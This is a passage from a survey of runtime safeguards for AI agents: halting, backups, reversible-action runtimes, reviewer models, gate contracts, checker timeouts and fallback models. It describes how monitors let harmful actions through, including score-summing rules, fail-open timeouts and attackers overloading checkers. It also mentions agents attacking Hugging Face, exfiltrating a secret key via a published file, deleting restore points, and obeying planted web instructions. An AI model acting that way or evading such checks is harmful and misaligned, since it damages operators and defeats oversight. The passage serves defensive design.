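There is also no verified fallback that can finish an arbitrary task, so the usual fallback is to do nothing. That works when the plant does not change between commands, as in He and Yu's design, where a rejected change leaves the infrastructure as it was. But a chemical reactor that is losing its cooling keeps heating up while the agent waits. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice that language models give to plant operators, and counts holding, verifying and escalating as valid answers when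 evidence or authority is lacking. It also fixes how far ahead to check the consequences, so a model cannot leave out the harm from delay by looking only a short way ahead. Misra and colleagues state that the benchmark is not a switching controller and does not inherit the guarantees of one.

Finally, stopping the agent may not bring the plant to a terminal set. Suppose an agent takes an online shop offline to move its database and halts halfway. The shop stays offline, with its records split between two places. Programs and other agents that the agent started may still be running. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents, built at Amazon, that retires all of an agent's descendants along with it and deletes their permissions, but someone still has to repair the shop.

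### Refusing, halting and restoring

A refused action, a halted agent and a restored backup are different fallbacks, and each leaves some harm in place.

| Fallback | What it prevents or undoes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The effects of that action | Earlier effects, and the chance that the agent tries another route |
| Halt the agent | Everything the agent would have done next | Half-finished work, and anything already sent |
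| Restore a backup | Deleted or corrupted data | Leaked data, sent messages and payments |

Restoring a backup also removes legitimate changes. If an agent corrupts a shop's orders at 10:00 and staff notice at 16:00, restoring the 09:00 backup deletes seven hours of real orders along with the damage. Any parcels sent to wrong addresses in those hours are still on their way. The backup must also be inaccessible to the agent, which it was not in He and Yu's example.

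To halt an agent in time, its operator has to know that it is causing harm. Agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Halting them that day could prevent further attacks, but this one had ended a week earlier.

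### Acting freely where an undo exists

L3M lets an agent act without review if the runtime can undo the action or a person has limited the action's reach in advance. The agent may edit its own files because the runtime can restore them. It may also publish code or fetch web pages, which nothing can undo, as long as its permissions name the repositories and sites. A shell that runs arbitrary commands meets neither condition, so by default a reviewer checks every call to it.

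Before a tool changes a file, the runtime saves the old contents. If an edit turns state s into state s′, the proof shows that the reverse edit turns s′ back into s. The reverse edit runs only if it finds s′, so it will not run if, for example, somebody else has changed the file since. The theorem assumes that the storage system, Git, returns exactly what the runtime saved, and the saved copies last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them. Within those limits, the undo partly serves the purpose of a recoverable set, because any change the agent makes to the files can be reversed.

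An agent can cause harm even if every file change can be undone. Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file and publish that file. L3M permits both steps without review if the agent's permissions cover them, and undoing them does not make the key secret again.

When a call needs review, a second model judges whether it is safe, and the agent may defend the call, find another way or withdraw it. If they still disagree, a person decides. If nobody is present, the system rejects the call by default. If the reviewer cannot be reached, the system treats the call as unsafe.

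Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, in L3M and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a shell, review on, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

They conclude that about two thirds of what the shell achieves is possible without any call that needs review. Measured by successful attempts, which fell from 34 to 18, the share is just over half. Review made no clear difference to the success rate but roughly doubled model calls per successful attempt. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a dispute that a person would have had to settle. These experiments measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how much harm they prevented.

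### Gates that cannot offset one another

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) names Simplex and shields as the nearest predecessors of a "runtime assurance contract". The contract replaces the single safety rule with a list of gates that check, for example, whether the agent's information is current, whether it is allowed to do the task, and whether a qualified reviewer can respond in time. An action goes ahead only if every gate passes. If a gate fails or gives no result, the system must retry, switch to another component, escalate to a person, defer or stop.

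Suppose an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list. Under the contract, the agent must refresh the list and then ask a clinician for approval. If no clinician can answer before the deadline, the order waits or the process stops, but the order is never approved by default. If the order changes after approval, the approval lapses. The contract thus includes the reviewers' workload in the state, a factor that would have been relevant to the backlog that stranded Waymo's cars.

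The alternative is to add up risk scores, so that a good result on one check can make up for a bad one on another. In an example from one vendor's documentation, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the system refuses an action at a total of 0.6, so an action that sets off only one alarm passes. On constructed cases of agents editing code, this rule admitted 56 of the 63 actions that the system should have blocked, while the gates admitted none. But Zabolotnii proves that if each alarm is either on or off, the two rules agree on every case when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25.

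The gates did worse on cases written by a model from another developer, which had not seen the gates. Of its 79 faulty actions, 35 passed. Some of these were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, and two were faults in the test itself. With those excluded, 16 of 62 faulty actions passed, or 26%. The tuned score admitted the same cases because both rules used the same detectors, and changing how a monitor combines its alarms cannot help with a danger that sets off none of them.

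Blocking has a price too. Zabolotnii warns that it can delay medical care or deny people a service.

### When the checker does not answer

A gate fails closed if it blocks an action when the checker is unavailable, and fails open if it lets the action through. In Black-Box Simplex, a late check does not endanger the plant because the plant keeps following a stored safe plan. A language-model agent usually has no such plan, so when a check times out, the gate must either block the action or let it through unchecked.

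In *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), the response to a checker timeout depends on the action's risk. Irreversible operations, privileged tools and high-impact actions can fail closed, and the case goes to an auditor. Lower-risk actions may fail open, but the system must log and escalate them. If timeouts continue, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a degraded mode so that a slow checker does not cause cascading failures.

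Suppose an agent takes 10,000 low-risk actions a day, the checker times out on 1% of them, and one in 1,000 actions is harmful. If the system fails open, 100 actions a day run unchecked, and on average one of them does harm every ten days. Failing closed would instead block about 100 harmless actions a day. These figures assume that timeouts are unrelated to harm, but an attacker who can overload the checker could make it time out on a harmful action.

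The rule also depends on labelling risk correctly. Deleting the restore points looked like a routine clean-up, and would have gone through during a timeout if the system had labelled it low-risk. A working undo is better evidence of low risk than a label, so designers could let a gate fail open only for actions that the runtime can reverse.

Malomgré and Simoens demonstrate their architecture in two settings, a learned safety score for positions in space and a simulated assistant that drafts replies to patients. Neither demonstration tests the timeout rule.

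### Dividing the check among layers or models

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can be enough, because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot instructed to visit three rooms. Before it moves, a first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the house rules. A second layer compares the plan with the current situation and blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room. While the robot moves, a third layer enforces limits on its motion.

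Bensalem and colleagues propose a three-layer design in which each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If a layer's assumption holds, the layer delivers its guarantee with a certain probability, and the next layer assumes that guarantee. If each of the three guarantees holds in 99% of runs, all three hold together in at least 97%, however the failures are related. When the second layer detects that conditions have worsened, it restricts the plan, hands control to a person or brings the robot to a minimal risk condition. Their position paper reports no experiments and lists estimating the probabilities as an open problem, because an agent's runs are not independent samples.

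He and Yu have a panel of models, rather than a single model, vote on each proposed infrastructure change. The models examine the evidence in different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, before voting. The panel cannot change anything itself. A separate gate carries out the change only if the weighted votes pass a threshold that rises with the risk and no model with veto power objects with high confidence.

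In tests on synthetic scenarios, a single model that checked its own proposals approved 18.5% of unsafe changes. The panel approved 0.3%, or about two of 600 trials, and rejected 3.1% of safe changes. In a stress test that made the models always fail together, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. Duplicate controllers have the same weakness when they share a fault. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds. A car at 20 m/s would travel up to 82 m in that time, but a firewall change can usually be delayed that long.

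### Handing over to a less capable model

Developers can also pass a flagged request to another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes classifiers meant to detect content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers sometimes flag harmless conversations, which users can then continue with Sonnet 4, an earlier model that poses a lower risk in this area.

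False alarms do less harm when the fallback answers instead of refusing, because a chemistry student with a harmless question still gets help. Developers can therefore use a more sensitive trigger.

Unlike a verified fallback controller, the earlier model is another large neural network, and nobody has proved what it will do when it takes over a conversation. It is considered safe because tests found it less able to help with certain kinds of harm. Those tests are reasonable evidence when the danger comes from expert knowledge that the model lacks.

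Lower capability is a poor reason to trust a fallback model when the danger is an action. Deleting a folder of restore points takes little skill, and a weaker model with the same permissions could also delete it, or more easily misread its name. The weaker model also receives the same conversation, including any malicious instruction planted by a web page. For an agent, the handover should therefore reduce the permissions as well as change the model. In L3M, a person or a parent agent sets the permissions, and no text that a model reads can widen them. The same limits apply to a replacement model.

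### Programmes that aim at formal guarantees

Some researchers hope to supply the known dynamics that agents lack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), follows the same approach. It aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that assesses and reduces the risks of other agents. This system is unrelated to the gatekeeper algorithm for choosing when to switch.

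Such a design could use a backup controller in two situations. If the verifier cannot prove a proposed action safe in time, the system could continue with the last plan the verifier proved safe, as in Black-Box Simplex. If observations contradict the world model, every proof that relies on the model is in doubt, including any about the backup. The backup then needs a guarantee that rests on weaker assumptions, for example one that depends only on what its tools can reach.

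The theorems about L3M are of this more modest kind. They concern single checks in the runtime and hold whatever the language model tries to do. For example, Eisenach and colleagues prove that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's own folders. They do not claim a safety theorem for a whole session, and their proofs do not show that the agent's edits inside those folders are correct.
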